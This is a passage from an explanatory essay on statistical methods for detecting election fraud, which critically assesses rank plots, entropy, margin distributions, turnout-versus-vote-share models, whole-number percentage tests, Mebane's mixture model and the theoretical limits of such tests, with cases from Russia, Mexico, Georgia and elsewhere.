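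One of Sobyanin's methods was to rank the parties by votes and plot the logarithm of each party's votes against the logarithm of its rank. Sobyanin expected a straight line in an honest election and treated departures from it as fraud. Myagkov and Ordeshook recall in *Russian Elections* that Sobyanin also argued from the official returns that officials had falsified the referendum count. The rank plot can't show that directly, because a referendum has only two options and any two points lie on a straight line.

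Strategic voting can easily bend the line without any fraud. Suppose the true support for ten parties follows the line exactly, with the second party half as popular as the first, the third one-third as popular, and so on. Their shares run from 34.1% for the first party down to 5.7% for the sixth, 4.9% for the seventh and 3.4% for the tenth. If a party needs 5% to win seats, many supporters of the bottom four will vote for a larger party instead. If three-quarters of them do, and they spread out in proportion to the larger parties' support, the sixth party ends up with 6.5% and the seventh with 1.2%. The line stays straight as far as the sixth party and then drops sharply.

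Rules on who may stand can have a similar effect. If the seventh and eighth parties merge to clear the threshold, the new party takes fourth place with 9.1%, and several others move down a rank. If a small party fails to collect enough signatures to register, its voters vote for another party or stay at home.

The estimate of the number of false ballots is even weaker than the claim that there were some. To infer millions of false ballots from a bend in the plot, the analyst must know where the line would have run without fraud. The analyst can either fit that line to the suspect returns or assume its slope, and a different slope gives a different amount of fraud. On a logarithmic scale, a given number of false ballots also moves the points for the largest parties least, and fraud matters most there. In the example, giving the first party an extra 3% of the national vote raises its total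 by only 9%, which would be hard to see on the plot, whereas strategic voting cut the seventh party's total by 75%.

Even vote counts that follow Brazil's power law would fail Sobyanin's test. With an exponent of 1, moving down a fixed number of ranks cuts a candidate's votes by a fixed percentage. This gives a straight line if rank is on a linear scale, but a curve if it is on a logarithmic scale, as in Sobyanin's test. Deckert and colleagues had good reason to criticize the method for lacking a theory of voting.

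*Using Mathematical Methods for Electoral Fraud Detection*, by Buzin, Grishin and colleagues, dates the Russian debate about such methods to Sobyanin and Vladislav Sukhovolsky's work in 1994 and 1995, which public officials criticized. Buzin's *The Modification of Sobyanin-Soukhovolsky Method* describes the technique now named after them, a different one that relates turnout to vote share.

### The PRI's smooth curves

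Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held federal power for about 70 years, until 2000. It was known for its corporate vote, the votes that its affiliated unions and associations delivered as a bloc. *On the Corporate Votes and their relation with Daisy Models* (Hernández-Saldaña, 2008) examines the party's votes at 113,423 polling stations in 2000, 121,367 in 2003 and 125,962 in 2006. No ordinary station could have more than 750 registered voters, so the stations were roughly comparable in size. The histograms of votes per station were smooth, with one clear peak and a long right tail.

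Hernández-Saldaña compared them with a family of curves from physics called daisy models. To construct one, scatter points at random along a line, keep every fourth point, delete the others and measure the gaps between the points that remain. This gives the model of rank 3. Keeping every fifth point gives rank 4, and so on. If s is a gap divided by the average gap, the frequency of s in the model of rank r is

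P(s) = (r + 1)^(r+1) / r! × s^r × e^(−(r+1)s).

In the comparison, s is a station's PRI vote, adjusted so that the average is 1. The formula is a special case of the gamma distribution, which statisticians use for many kinds of positive, skewed quantities.

For both chambers of Congress in 2006, rank 3 fitted the whole histogram. The standard deviation in a rank-3 model is half the mean, which is consistent with the 2006 vote for the lower house, where the PRI averaged 90 votes per station with a standard deviation of 44. The other fits were rougher. In 2000, rank 6 or 7 fitted the peak and rank 4 fitted the tail, but stations with very few PRI votes did not follow the curve. In the 2006 presidential vote, rank 3 fitted the peak and rank 2 fitted the tail. The party's candidate got about 20% fewer votes in that election than its lists for Congress. Hernández-Saldaña shows no fit for 2003.

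The paper attributes the curves to the corporate vote but doesn't clearly explain how that vote would produce them. It doesn't mention fraud. It also doesn't separate the corporate votes from the others, so they may not be the cause. Any party whose support varies moderately across stations of similar size will tend to have a histogram with one peak and a long tail. An analyst who can choose the rank, and use a second rank for the tail, will often find a good match.

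The study does show that a party famous for organized voting can have a very regular distribution. In the 2006 data, the PRI's histogram was clearer than those of the two leading parties, which looked like mixtures of several processes. Someone who took a smooth curve as a sign of spontaneous, individual voting would have picked the PRI, the party with the best-known political machine. But the study is not evidence that the PRI cheated, because a union member who votes as the union asks has still cast a genuine ballot.

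### Entropy

A single number can also summarize a distribution. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how evenly votes are spread over the options. El Deeb (2023), in *Entropic Spatial Auto-correlation of Voter Uncertainty and Voter Transitions in Parliamentary Elections*, uses it to compare electoral districts in Lebanon. If the parties' shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

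H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The entropy of a vote distribution is zero when one party gets every vote and highest when all parties get equal shares. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and the maximum for three parties is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Suppose 600 people vote in a precinct and split evenly among parties A, B and C. Someone then stuffs the box with 400 ballots for A. In a second precinct, 1,000 people vote and 600 of them really prefer A.

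| Precinct | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before stuffing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.58 bits |
| First, after stuffing | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1.37 bits |
| Second, honest landslide | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1.37 bits |
| Second, after officials move 200 votes from A to B | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1.52 bits |
| Second, after officials swap the totals of A and B | 200 | 600 | 200 | 1.37 bits |

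The stuffed precinct and the honest landslide have the same entropy because they have the same counts. Fraud can also raise entropy if it helps a party that was behind. The last row is the worst case for the method. Officials have reversed the result, but the entropy hasn't changed because the formula doesn't depend on which party has which share.

One way around this would be to compare a party's entropy with its entropy in earlier, clean elections. Ibarra López and Hernández-Saldaña considered whether this could reveal the mass vote buying that critics accused the PRI of in 2012. They concluded that it could not, because the party's vote distribution had kept much the same shape in every election since 2000. They call this a demonstration, but it is more of an inference, since they did not calculate the entropies or formally test how well the curves fitted. The inference is reasonable because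 earlier research had documented vote buying by all the Mexican parties over two decades, and if it was present throughout, a comparison with the past would show no change. They conclude that the regularities of elections may include manipulation.

Entropy is more useful when the analyst has the individual ballots. Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies*, studied the September 2024 council election in Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow. Each voter could mark up to five of 11 candidates, which allowed 1,023 different valid ballots. Observers recorded the counts at all nine polling stations as officials read out the ballots one by one. Podlazov and Makarov calculated the entropy over the 1,023 possible ballots instead of over the candidates' totals. This entropy would have been about 10 bits if everyone had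 marked ballots at random, and 1 bit if voters had split evenly between two fixed lists.

In a companion paper, *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence*, the two researchers also use photographs and video to argue that someone opened the sealed ballot bags overnight at seven of the nine stations. Russian courts rejected the case and refused to call witnesses, so this evidence rests on the researchers' reading of the images.

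Station 215, where they found no sign of fraud, had the highest entropy. Station 218 had less than 1 bit per ballot, and its officials read out 382 ballots in a row with marks for the same five candidates. The measure works well so far, and shuffling the ballots before the count can't defeat it because their order doesn't affect the entropy.

Station 212 had the second-highest entropy, although both of its bags showed signs of tampering. Podlazov and Makarov think the people responsible filled in the false ballots in many different ways, avoiding the opposition candidates instead of always marking the same five names. Because varied false ballots raise entropy, Podlazov and Makarov treat it as a relative measure with no normal absolute value.

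A relative measure needs comparable precincts, which are hard to find even in one small town. Vlasikha had three districts with different candidates, and station 215 was in the same district as only two of the others. The number of ballots also limits entropy. A station with n ballots cannot have an entropy above log₂ n, which is 8.9 bits for the 473 ballots at station 215 and 8.0 bits for the 256 at station 213. These differences would produce some of the gap between stations even without fraud.

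### Margins and turnout in 34 countries

The best evidence for a universal pattern comes from Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*. For each electoral unit, which could be a constituency, a county or a polling booth, they divided the winner's margin over the runner-up by the number of valid votes cast, which they call the turnout, to get a ratio μ. If three candidates receive 500, 300 and 200 votes, μ is (500 − 300)/1,000 = 0.2.

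Their model is extremely simple. Each unit has three candidates, and each candidate draws a random number between 0 and 1. A candidate's share of the vote is that number divided by the sum of all three. Draws of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, give shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, and μ is 0.17. When the number of voters is large, the frequency of μ over many units is

P(μ) = (1 − μ)(5 + 7μ) / ((1 + μ)²(1 + 2μ)²).

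The average μ is about 0.2. About 39% of contests have a margin below 10% of the vote, and 8% have a margin above 50%.

Pal and colleagues then divided each country's values of μ by that country's average and compared the results with the model. In 32 of the 34 countries with enough data, the distribution closely followed the predicted curve, with some scatter. The two exceptions were Ethiopia in 2010 and Belarus from 2004 to 2019, whose elections other researchers and observers had already criticized. Pal and colleagues propose treating a marked departure from the curve as a warning of malpractice.

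This is much more impressive than the power laws, because the curve comes from a stated model and has no exponent to adjust for each country. In a follow-up, *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics*, Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2025) found the same curve in India at scales from polling booths with about a thousand voters to constituencies with about a million. They caution that small data sets can depart from the curve even when the election is fair. To predict the votes of winners and runners-up at polling booths, they also had to tune the model by assuming two candidates instead of three.

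But the list of countries that fit includes Zimbabwe, Uganda, Nigeria and Myanmar, where allegations of serious fraud have been common. The Nigerian data begin in 2003, and ward counts from that year's election failed Beber and Scacco's last-digit test. Pal and colleagues also pooled all of a country's elections, in Britain's case from 1832 to 2019, so one fraudulent election could go undetected among many clean ones. They don't report a false alarm rate or any measure of statistical power.

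Dividing by each country's average also removes useful information. The average margin is about 8% of the average turnout in Japan and about 37% in Zimbabwe, yet after the division both countries fit the curve. The division may also explain why Ethiopia does not fit. Its average margin was about 84% of its average turnout, and no margin can exceed 100%, so no Ethiopian constituency could be much more than 1.2 times the average. About a third of the universal curve lies beyond that point. For Belarus, where the average was about 54%, about a sixth of the curve is out of reach. Both countries were bound to fail because their contests were so one-sided. Extreme one-sidedness is a good reason to examine an election more closely, but an analyst can see it without the curve, and a hugely popular party would produce it without fraud.

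Whether a good fit is evidence against fraud depends on the kind of fraud. If someone stuffed every ballot box with extra votes for the local winner, equal to a tenth of the votes cast, no margin would be below 9%. The curve is highest at zero, so with enough data the gap would be obvious, and a good fit is evidence against that kind of fraud.

If officials in every unit swap the totals of the winner and the runner-up, they reverse every result but leave each margin and turnout unchanged, so the fit is exactly as good as before. The test's power against this fraud therefore equals its false alarm rate, and a pass does not change the odds that the election was honest.

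## Turnout, vote share and rounded percentages

Most of the tests described so far flag departures from a regularity in election results. The most successful tests in election forensics are instead based on how a particular kind of fraud would change the numbers. Two such effects are especially useful for detecting fraud. Ballot stuffing raises both turnout and the winner's share, and officials who have to reach a target percentage tend to report a whole number or a figure just above one.

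### What added ballots do

Suppose a precinct has 1,000 registered voters and 500 of them vote, 250 for candidate A. Turnout and A's vote share are both 50%. Someone then adds 200 ballots for A. A now has 450 of 700 ballots, so turnout is 70% and A's share is 64%.

Turnout rises because every added ballot counts as a voter. A's share rises because A gets all of the added ballots but only half of the real ones. If V people voted and W of them chose A, adding b ballots for A raises A's share by

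b(V − W) / (V(V + b)),

which is positive unless A already had every vote. Here it comes to 14 percentage points.

A single precinct could have these figures without fraud. But people who stuff ballot boxes seldom reach every precinct, and they add different amounts in different places. On a chart of turnout against A's share, the untouched precincts form a cloud around 50% and 50%, while the stuffed ones form a trail toward the corner where both reach 100%. Analysts call this trail the "Russian tail", as RFE/RL's *The Russian Tail* explains. Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia point out that removing opponents' ballots lowers turnout instead. If someone throws away 100 of the 250 ballots against A, A's share rises to 62.5% but turnout falls to 40%.

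A related check uses A's votes as a percentage of all registered voters. *A new approach to statistical analysis of election results* (2022) explains that if A has about half the vote, 100 extra voters should bring A about 50 extra votes. In the stuffed precinct, all 200 extra ballots went to A.

An energetic campaign can produce the same pattern, because 200 extra supporters at the polls change a precinct's turnout and vote share exactly as 200 stuffed ballots do. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, found a similar problem with some popular statistical claims about the 2020 US election, which cited accurate figures that a fair election could have produced.

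### The model of Klimek and colleagues

Klimek and colleagues built a simulation to estimate how much ballot stuffing would explain a country's results. It has two main parameters. The incremental fraud parameter, fᵢ, is the share of electoral units where the winner gains some extra ballots and some of the opponents' votes. The extreme fraud parameter, fₑ, is the share of units where the winner takes almost every vote, so that turnout and support both approach 100%.

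For each unit, the program follows these steps:

1. Take the number of eligible voters, N, from the real data.
2. Draw an honest turnout a and an honest vote share v from two bell curves, whose centers are the most common values in the real data.
3. With probability fᵢ, draw a fraud intensity x between 0 and 1. Give the winner a fraction x of the nonvoters and a fraction x^α of the opponents' votes.
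4. With probability fₑ, do the same with an intensity close to 1.

After incremental fraud, the winner has

N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α(1 − v)a] votes.

In the example precinct, with x = 0.4 and α = 2, the winner gets 490 of 700 votes, made up of 250 real votes, 200 added ones and 40 taken from opponents. The exponent α sets the balance between the two methods, with most of the fraud being stuffing when α is above 1 and miscounting when it is below 1. The program tries values of fᵢ and fₑ in steps of 0.01 and keeps the pair that best reproduces the real distribution of the winner's vote. It repeats this 100 times and averages the results.

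In step 2, Klimek and colleagues estimate the spread of honest results only from units below the most common value, because stuffing pushes results upward. They can then attribute any extra spread above that value to fraud. This works if honest results are roughly symmetrical, but an honest skew toward high values can look like stuffing.

| Election | Incremental fraud, fᵢ | Extreme fraud, fₑ |
|---|---|---|
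| Russia 2003 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| Russia 2007 | 0.64 | 0.038 |
| Russia 2011 | 0.64 | 0.033 |
| Russia 2012 | 0.39 | 0.021 |
| Uganda | 0.49 | 0.011 |
| Nine other countries | about 0 | about 0 |

The other nine were Austria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Poland, Romania, Spain and Switzerland. This test separated the countries much more cleanly than any digit test did, but with no false alarms in nine countries, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 28%. The estimates change little with the size of the units. Even when Klimek and colleagues combined Russia's results into about 85 regions, fᵢ stayed more than ten standard deviations above zero.

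Canada and Finland, two of the nine countries, show how the model handles differences that fraud did not cause. Canada's Conservatives won 16.5% in Quebec but more than 40% in eight of the other twelve provinces and territories, so the chart has two clusters. Turnout was similar in both, and the fraud estimates were zero. In Finland, a populist party mobilized voters across most of the country, which spread out the winning party's cluster. Klimek and colleagues accept that mobilization may affect fᵢ but argue that it cannot explain extreme fraud.

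That seems broadly right for Russia, where about 3,000 units in 2011 reported near-total turnout and unanimous support for the ruling party, United Russia. Temporary polling stations may account for some of the full turnout. These stations, at airports for instance, have no voter list in advance, so officials record turnout there as 100%. They make up 3–5% of Russian stations, but the recording rule doesn't explain why everyone at a station would vote for the same party. The incremental figure deserves more caution, because the estimate of "fraud in 64% of units" depends on the assumption of symmetry. Bochsler and colleagues say that ballot stuffing "or other irregularities" could cause the suspicious component.

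Regional differences are the main difficulty. If cities have 50% turnout and give A 40%, while villages have 70% turnout and give A 70%, the country as a whole will show a strong link between turnout and support for A even if neither group does. Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues (2017) addressed this in one test in *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* by comparing each polling station only with others in its district. They subtracted the district's average turnout from each station's turnout, divided by the district's standard deviation, and did the same for vote share. This adjustment removes the evidence of fraud if officials stuff every box in a district equally.

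They used these adjusted figures to look for pressure on voters, which they expected to be worst in small stations, where opponents are easier to identify and observers visit less often. In Turkey, the smallest stations had higher turnout and a higher share of "Yes" votes than the large ones in the same districts, and the gap was wider than in a reference set of trusted elections. But a district can contain both a town and conservative villages, so some of the gap may have arisen without any pressure on voters.

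Their separate stuffing test gave fᵢ = 0.058, about three standard deviations above zero. If the model is right and nobody stuffed any boxes, the chance of an estimate at least this large is 0.15%. They call this the probability that no stuffing happened, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. The test also used the figures without the adjustment for districts.

### Whole-number percentages in Russia

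Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, found an excess of whole-number percentages that honest campaigning could hardly produce. They examined seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations, and counted the stations in each election where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number.

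At a large station, turnout and the winner's vote share each have about a one in ten chance of falling within 0.05 percentage points of a whole percentage, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The chance can be higher at small stations. With exactly 100 registered voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore left out stations with fewer than 100 voters and simulated the election at the rest 10,000 times. They kept each station's size and treated its reported turnout and result as the true probabilities that a person would vote and would choose the winner.

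In 2000 and 2003, the number of polling stations with whole-number percentages was within the normal range. From 2004 on, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most of these elections and almost 2,000 in 2008. Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland showed no excess.

The excess appeared mostly above 70% and was largest at multiples of five, such as 75%, 80% and 85%. Kobak and colleagues suggest that higher authorities judged stations by their percentages, so local officials adjusted the counts to produce attractive ones. For example, 70% of 974 registered voters is 681.8, so an official who wants 70% turnout needs 682 ballots, which gives 70.02%. An official would rather report 70.02% than 69.98%, which also explains why the peaks rise sharply at the whole number and fall away gradually above it.

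Officials rounding their counts can't explain the excess of whole percentages. The official forms contain only counts, and reaching a whole percentage usually requires a count that isn't round, like 682. When Kobak and colleagues left out stations with counts ending in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. They also found nothing unusual at percentages ending in .5. Honest voters could produce this excess only if thousands of them coordinated their choices to make the percentages whole.

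Most of the excess came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions. Bashkortostan, which passed the second-digit test in 2008, had the second-highest peak of any region. Without the 15 regions, the cluster near 100% turnout and 100% support disappeared too, and the link between turnout and the winner's share became much weaker. The two tests flagged largely the same regions even though rounding and stuffing leave different traces, which is the best evidence for both methods.

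The model of Klimek and colleagues and the whole-number test do not always agree. The model estimated incremental fraud in 31% of Russian units in 2003, when whole percentages were no more common than chance would predict. Officials may have stuffed ballot boxes that year without aiming for target percentages, or regional differences may have inflated the estimate. The whole-number test can't settle this, because it doesn't measure the total amount of fraud. Officials can cheat without producing a whole percentage, and a station that reports one may still have many genuine ballots.

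### Rozenas's vote-share test

Some round vote shares are common even in honest elections, a problem for this kind of analysis that the political scientist Arturas Rozenas examined. They are common because many different vote counts produce the same simple fraction. In a precinct with 1,000 voters, a party can get exactly 50% in 500 ways, from 1 vote out of 2 to 500 out of 1,000. It can get exactly 63.9% in only one way, by receiving 639 votes when everyone votes. A detailed histogram of honest results will therefore have spikes at simple fractions such as 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3.

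Rozenas's test estimates smooth distributions of turnout and support, uses them to simulate about 1,000 clean elections with the real precinct sizes, and records how high spikes get by chance. It counts only spikes in the real results that are higher than in every simulation, and converts the excess into a share of precincts. For Russia, the estimate rose from 0.24% of precincts in 2003 to about 1% in 2011 and 2012. For Canada's 2011 election, it was 0.07%, barely distinguishable from zero. Chance could explain the tallest spike in Russia's 2011 results, which was at 50%, but there were suspicious spikes at higher percentages, such as 75% and 85%.

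Rozenas also planted round vote shares in simulated elections. His test estimated the planted amounts fairly accurately, whereas the last-digit test missed them and the second-digit test flagged even the clean election.

*A new approach to statistical analysis of election results* argues that regional differences in turnout or support can make honest results depart from a normal distribution, and it applies this objection to all the methods proposed so far. The objection is a serious problem for the model of Klimek and colleagues. It matters much less for Rozenas's test, because that test doesn't assume a normal distribution and regional differences would not produce narrow spikes at 75% and 85%. The test's main limitation is that it detects only fraud that produces round percentages. It will miss an official who aims for 75.3%, so its 1% estimate is probably a lower bound on fraud in Russia.

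### Mebane's mixture model

Walter Mebane's later method, eforensics, is a mixture model. It treats the results as a blend of three groups of precincts, those with no fraud, incremental fraud and extreme fraud, and estimates which group each precinct belongs to. In a 2024 talk to the National Press Foundation, Mebane said the model also estimates how many of the leader's votes were "manufactured" from people who stayed at home and how many were "stolen" from opponents. It can allow for different normal levels of turnout and support in each county or province.

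Mebane tests the model against court decisions. In France in 2017, Mexico in 2006 and Uganda in 2006, courts were more likely to annul results or uphold complaints in places where the model estimated more fraud. This is some evidence that the model responds to real problems, but not that its totals are right. In Uganda, the model flagged 4,625 polling stations, while the courts confirmed malpractice at 355. Courts can easily miss fraud, so undetected fraud may explain some of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

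More worryingly, in two of Mebane's own examples, the model flagged 18% of polling stations in Uganda's 2011 presidential election and 17% of precincts in Ohio's 2004 vote for US president. It estimated about 178,000 fraudulent votes in Ohio, where no court or recount found anywhere near that many. The two cases do differ in extreme fraud, which the model flagged at 447 stations in Uganda and 5 precincts in Ohio.

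In 2025, Mebane applied the model to Pennsylvania's 2024 presidential vote and estimated more potentially fraudulent votes than Donald Trump's margin of victory. A group questioning the election result used his paper in its campaign. Walker and Huseman (2026), in *His model was built to detect voter fraud*, asked ten experts about the method, and all ten doubted that it can accurately detect fraud in US elections. Three of them, Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith, ran the model on simulated elections without any fraud. It estimated about as much fraud in these as Mebane had estimated in Pennsylvania.

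According to Meredith, the model fits the data better by classifying some precincts as fraudulent. It must assign precincts with both high turnout and high support for the winner to some group, and the available groups are labelled fraud. In Pennsylvania, registered Republicans turned out at higher rates than Democrats in nearly every county, which would produce this pattern without fraud.

The simulations did not surprise Mebane, because an election without deliberate fraud can still contain strong mobilization or strategic voting, which the model may count as fraud. The Pennsylvania paper itself acknowledges that most or almost all of the manufactured votes may be false positives, and Mebane says that "nothing about the model per se" can separate fraud from these other causes. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it means the model alone cannot show whether officials cheated.

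According to Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026), Mebane's model flagged South Korea's 2020 election, in which the country's Supreme Court found no misconduct. In *Fraud Detection Without Specificity*, Kim (2026) ran the model 228 times on Korean elections from 2002 to 2025 and on synthetic data with similar turnout and vote shares but no fraud. The model classified 5–31% of the synthetic units as fraudulent. Its estimates for real elections and their synthetic counterparts had a correlation of 0.98.

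That correlation is slightly weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because fraud in a real election would also shape the synthetic data built to resemble it. But the model's largest fraud estimates were for presidential elections between 2002 and 2012, before anyone alleged fraud, rather than for the disputed vote of 2020. At least in Korea, the model seems to measure very little besides the shape of the results.

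Kirill Kalinin, who worked with Mebane on these methods, told Walker and Huseman that the methods work well in autocracies but perhaps not in democracies. Part of the reason may be that where fraud is common, even a test that flags nearly everything will usually be right.

### Georgia in 2024

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, officially won 53.92% of the vote in the October 2024 parliamentary election, but an exit poll had put it at 41%. The opposition rejected the result. In *Statistical and Mathematical Evidence of Rigged Parliamentary Elections in Georgia*, Osmanov, Ghaghanidze and colleagues (2024) concluded that the election was rigged and that the most likely number of manipulated votes was 175,000.

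Their program simulated fair elections in which the party won about 54%. It drew each precinct's support from a bell curve centered on the party's official share in the electoral district, with the same spread for every district. The real results had fewer precincts than the simulations at around 60% support and more at higher levels. Osmanov and colleagues converted this difference into 140,000 to 200,000 votes using one width for the histogram's bars, and 90,000 to 245,000 using another.

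The estimate depends on what counts as normal variation, and the assumptions about this are weak. Osmanov and colleagues argue that precincts within a district should have similar results because officials assign voters to them at random, often by street. But assignment by street isn't politically random, because neighbors tend to have similar incomes, jobs and ethnic backgrounds, and a district may include both a town and remote villages.

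Using a single spread is also a problem. The simulations matched urban precincts fairly well, and the gap appeared in rural ones. If support varies more between villages than between city neighborhoods even without fraud, the program will predict too many rural precincts near the middle and too few with very high support. Osmanov and colleagues treat this mismatch as fraud.

When they gave each district its own spread, the party's simulated total was only 51–52%, and they took this as further evidence of manipulation. It looks more like a fault in the simulation, because draws above and below a district's official share should largely cancel out, keeping the total close to 54% whatever the spread. The four precincts where they found turnout above 100% are a better lead, because investigators can check the voter lists there.

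Other analysts found mixed evidence. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Dream statistics* (2024) reports no excess of whole percentages and says that turnout did not rise with the winner's vote. The analyst Ivan Shukshin still calculated that Georgian Dream would have had 49.25% without anomalous votes, which were mainly at polling stations with low turnout. PoliticsGeo's *How Georgia's 2024 Elections Were Systematically Rigged* reports no single relationship between turnout and support across the country and interprets this as a sign of local manipulation, though ordinary regional differences would also explain it.

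To explain the normal turnout, The Insider describes allegations that organizers paid people to stay at home and sent others to vote with their identity details. This would be hard to see in turnout figures, but an honest precinct would also have normal turnout, so only the witnesses' accounts support this explanation. Democracy & Freedom Watch (2026) disputes the case for a stolen election, which it says rested mainly on the exit poll and the supposed Russian tail. The published figures alone do not settle the dispute.

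### Which frauds leave a trace

Podlazov and Makarov suspect that someone swapped ballots overnight at one polling station in Vlasikha. A bag from the first day held 129 ballots, and 129 ballots for the same five candidates later turned up in long runs during the count. Such a swap leaves turnout unchanged, so a test that relies on turnout cannot detect it.

| Fraud | Effect on the published figures | Can these tests detect it? |
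|---|---|---|
| Adding ballots for the winner in some precincts | Turnout and the winner's share rise together | Often, but strong mobilization can look the same |
| Reporting almost total turnout and support at many stations | A second cluster appears near 100% | Yes |
| Adjusting counts to reach round percentages | Narrow peaks appear at whole numbers | Yes, if enough stations do it |
| Pressuring voters at small stations | Small stations differ from large ones nearby | Sometimes, if trusted elections provide a baseline |
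| Adding ballots at the same rate everywhere | The whole cloud of precincts moves | No |
| Replacing opponents' ballots one for one | The winner's share rises and turnout stays the same | Not from turnout |
| Throwing away opponents' ballots | The winner's share rises and turnout falls | Not by looking for stuffing, though a negative correlation may appear |
| Adjusting counts to reach varied, uneven percentages | No peaks appear | Not with the whole-number tests |
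| Voting in the name of people paid to stay at home | Turnout can look normal | Not reliably |
| Announcing a false national total without precinct results, as critics allege of Venezuela in 2024 | There are no precinct figures to examine | No |

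## Why coordinated manipulation can look regular

On a chart of precincts' turnout against vote share, stuffing a few ballot boxes pulls those precincts away from the rest, while adding ballots at the same rate everywhere shifts all the points together. Officials who improvise are unlikely to hit the same rate in every precinct. People following a common plan can come much closer, and software can do it exactly. Organized fraud can therefore be harder to find in published figures than amateur fraud, but a plan can also make the figures look less natural.

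Manipulation is coordinated when people carry it out across many units according to a common plan. The plan can vary by place. For example, it might exempt city precincts because observers go there. A shared motive is not enough. If a hundred officials each add ballots to please a governor who never told them how, their manipulation is not coordinated in this sense.

Perfect coordination is probably rare. Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud*, argue that local operatives, not the center, commit most electoral fraud. The operatives have different interests from the incumbent and tend to behave like a herd, delivering too much fraud or too little.

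### Three forms of coordination

A party can organize voters before the count, as the PRI did with its corporate vote in Mexico. The ballots are genuine, so the figures look like those of an election in which the party was more popular.

Manipulators can also apply one rule in every precinct. Di Franco, Petro and colleagues (2004), in *Small Vote Manipulations Can Swing Elections*, imagined the 2000 US presidential election with 90% of votes cast on electronic machines, each serving 200 voters. An attacker who changed the master copy of the software could make every machine switch one vote from George W. Bush to Al Gore. That would have moved 25 electoral votes and made Gore president by 291 to 246. If each machine had served 500 voters and five-sixths of votes had been electronic, one switched vote per machine would still have overcome the margin in Florida.

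Manipulation that follows the same rule in every precinct can still be detected. The Heritage Foundation suggests that adding a fixed number of ballots to each precinct would also probably escape a Benford test, but this is true only if the number is small. Suppose a candidate's counts run from 100 to 1,000 and follow Benford's law exactly, so that 30.1% of them begin with 1. Adding 5 votes to each count lowers that share to 29.2%, which is hard to notice, but adding 50 lowers it to 19.8%. Adding 50 ballots would also raise turnout far more in small precincts than in large ones.

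Finally, a central office can ignore the ballots and invent the results for every precinct. This gives the manipulators the most freedom. They could simulate a plausible election and publish the output, as long as the votes add up and no precinct has more voters than are registered there.

### A limit on every test

How well any test can do against these schemes depends on the total variation distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of the published figures in an honest election and Q their distribution after manipulation. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

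TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events E, of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same figures. For discrete data, such as digits, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all values x.

In an honest vote count, each digit from 0 to 9 has a 10% probability of being the last digit. An official who invents counts might use 0 and 5 as the last digit with a probability of 20% each, and the other eight digits with 7.5% each. These probabilities differ from the honest ones by 10 percentage points for each of the first two digits and 2.5 points for each of the other eight. The differences add up to 40 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.2.

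Every test divides the possible figures into those it flags and those it passes. "The test flags the figures" is therefore an event. Its probability under P is the false alarm rate, and its probability under Q is the power. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the largest difference for any event, so

power ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P, Q).

A test that uses one last digit and has a false alarm rate of 5% can catch this official at most 25% of the time. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves an equivalent result, that the false alarm rate and the rate of missed frauds add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q). One test reaches this limit by flagging the figures whenever they are at least as probable under Q as under P. To use it, the analyst has to know precisely what the manipulators did.

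More data can increase the distance. The test for zeros and fives in the first section detected 99.5% of elections in which officials invented all 100 counts this way, with a false alarm rate of 3.4%, so the distance for all 100 digits together must be at least 0.96. But for independent counts, the total distance cannot exceed the sum of the distances for the individual counts. If each of those is zero, the total is also zero, and adding more precincts doesn't make the manipulation any easier to detect.

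Combining tests does not overcome the limit either, because a rule for combining tests is itself a test and cannot find a difference that is not in the figures. Johnson (2021), in *Constraining Localized Vote Tampering in the 2020 US Presidential Election*, argues that a large collection of different statistical models is likely to be the most sensitive to fraud. This is reasonable when each model detects a different trace.

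In practice, the analyst doesn't know how popular the candidates really were, so there is a different honest distribution P for each possible level of support. The test needs a low false alarm rate for all of them. The limit applies to each one separately, so the honest distribution closest to Q sets the tightest limit. Manipulators therefore only have to produce figures that some believable honest election could have produced, even if those figures differ from what would have happened without manipulation.

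Suppose 1,000 voting machines each record 200 votes, and voters are evenly split between two candidates. Without fraud, each candidate averages about 100 votes per machine. If the software switches one vote per machine to the same candidate, that candidate's average rises to about 101. An analyst who knew that support was exactly 50% could flag any average above 100.5. This test would have a false alarm rate of about 1.3% and a power of about 98.7%. Without that knowledge, the analyst could hardly detect the switching, because an honest election with 50.5% support would produce nearly the same counts. Di Franco and colleagues warn that officials might dismiss such a change as "random noise", but an honest one-point lead would be an even more convincing explanation.

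### Switching 15% of the opposing ballots

A larger fraud can match an honest election exactly. Suppose candidate A has 48% support in every precinct, and each voter decides independently. Someone then switches each ballot against A to a ballot for A with 15% probability, independently of the other ballots.

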